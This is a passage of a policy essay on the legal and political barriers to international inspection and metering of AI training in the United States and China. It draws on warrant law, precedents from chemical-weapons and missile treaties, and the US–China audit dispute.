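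Inspectors would then need legal authority to enter private buildings. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. A judge can issue one without evidence that the business has done anything wrong, as long as the inspection follows a neutral plan. The Court exempts closely regulated industries from the warrant requirement, but by 2015 it had identified only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards.

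The Senate set a stricter rule for chemical weapons inspections. If a company refuses a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to expect evidence of a violation. If Congress copied this rule for AI, routine visits and permanent meters would cause little difficulty. But if a company refused a surprise visit to look for a hidden training run, the government would need evidence strong enough to convince a judge. That evidence might come from a foreign intelligence service that did not want to reveal it.

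Direct authority faces a further problem under the Constitution, which specifies how the government must appoint officials who exercise significant federal power. An international official who ordered a developer in Texas to stop training would not have been appointed that way. Courts have also been wary of rules that international bodies make after the United States has joined them. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members as law that American courts could enforce, because doing so would raise serious constitutional questions. So if an AI body voted to lower its compute threshold, the new threshold might not bind American developers until an American authority adopted it.

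Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by creating a national regulator and requiring it to adopt the international body's thresholds and carry out the body's orders, subject to quick review by a judge. Developers would then receive every order from an American official. This arrangement would legally be based on consent, but it would work almost like direct authority if the statute left the official little discretion.

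The national-security exceptions are harder to overcome. The American act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, even though the convention allows no such refusal. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. A similar rule for AI would stop a foreign team from taking a developer's checkpoints home to re-run part of the training. America's Additional Protocol with the IAEA excludes activities of "direct national security significance", and the United States decides which activities those are. Even with that exclusion, the protocol, signed in 1998, took more than ten years to enter into force. If a president regarded the leading models as military assets, the same wording in an AI agreement could exempt most of the important data centres.

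The United States has nonetheless let a rival keep inspectors outside a private factory. The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet medium-range missiles let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. For 13 years, Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched the gates of the Hercules company's plant in Magna, Utah, while Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile but had no general right to enter the workshops. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Meters on a data centre's power supply and cables would apply the same principle, measuring what enters and leaves without revealing most of the secrets inside.

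### Obstacles in China

Opponents of a treaty have fewer ways to stop it in China than in the United States. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and in practice it follows the Communist Party's leadership. Regulators can already order a company to take an AI service offline, and no independent court is likely to delay an order to stop training. If the leadership wanted a limit, Chinese officials could probably enforce it faster than American officials could.

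Chinese law is much more restrictive about what information foreigners may receive. Under Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. An international inspector might count as neither, but a company would be unlikely to rely on that. The counter-espionage law, which the legislature widened in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security, and officials have wide discretion to decide which ones do. Engineers who spoke to inspectors would need explicit legal protection, and they might not trust it.

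China's record with international bodies is mixed. It has received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Chinese contractors hold more seabed exploration contracts than any other country's. It accepted binding rulings on trade when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and it removed its export quotas on rare-earth metals after losing a case about them. But it refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration and rejected the ruling in 2016. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. This suggests that China accepts outside authority over commerce far more readily than over territory or security, and its leaders may well see AI as a matter of both commerce and security.

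The dispute over company audits shows what kind of access China might allow. For years China kept the American audit board from inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audited Chinese companies listed on American exchanges. In 2020 Congress threatened to bar those companies from American markets if the refusals continued for three years. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the board announced that its inspectors, working in Hong Kong, had obtained complete access for the first time.

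The two sides described the agreement differently. The American board stressed that it alone chose which firms and audits to inspect, while the Chinese securities regulator stressed that the Americans would receive documents through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Each could tell its public that it had kept control. An AI agreement could be similarly ambiguous, but China had a strong commercial reason to compromise on audits and would have less reason to open its best AI laboratories to inspectors.

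### Terms that each country could accept

Trump's position at the UN rules out a multilateral version of either design for now. In the longer run, both countries might accept consent-based authority, particularly if they negotiate it as an arms-control agreement between themselves and invite others later. Neither looks likely to let an international official give orders directly to its developers. American courts would be an obstacle even if the president were willing. China's leaders face no such obstacle at home, but they have usually rejected outside control over security.

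The United States would doubt reports from Chinese regulators, because China has no free press to contradict them and whistleblowers there take great risks. It would want instruments that send readings without a ministry's approval. China would worry that an American judge could delay an inspection, that a president could invoke national security, or that the next president could leave the treaty, so it would want an American statute with deadlines and a narrow exception for military sites.

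Equal treatment is also hard to define. By the figures Gomes cites, the United States has about five times as much AI cluster performance as China. Suppose this means 50 large sites in the United States and 10 of the same size in China. If each side may inspect ten sites a year, the Americans can see every Chinese site, but the Chinese can see only a fifth of the American ones. China would presumably ask instead that each side inspect the same share of the other's sites, or that all 60 sites have meters.

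The level of the limit raises a similar problem. If the largest American training run is four times the size of the largest Chinese one, a freeze at present sizes would preserve the American lead and give China little reason to sign. A common limit at the American level would let China catch up. The United States would accept that only if it valued early knowledge of Chinese training and protection from a Chinese breakthrough more than its lead. It could offer China chips, releasing them in stages as the meters there began to work. But China might doubt the offer if the United States could stop deliveries once the meters were in place, so each delivery would have to come at about the same time as China granted the matching access.

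### What would show a change

More signatures on voluntary declarations would be weak evidence of acceptance, since a government gives up little by signing them. The accord's deadlines of 31 December and 31 January are a better test of the companies than of the US government. Stronger evidence would be either country using the incident channel to report a failure by one of its own leading developers, or passing a law that requires developers to report such failures.

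The clearest sign that the United States might accept an international authority would be a bill that gave a regulator the right to enter data centres during training and limited the president's power to refuse foreign inspectors. In China, the clearest sign would be a legal exception that let named foreigners receive training records. Dialogue between the two countries could also produce a shared definition of training compute, which would be a sign because neither side would need one unless it was considering a limit.

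A trial inspection would be more convincing than any of these. The United States and China could try out their inspection methods before any treaty took effect, as American and Soviet scientists did for nuclear tests in 1988. Each could let the other meter one ordinary data centre for a few months, with no secret models inside and no limit to enforce. They would learn whether the instruments worked and whether their own security services would admit the other side's engineers.
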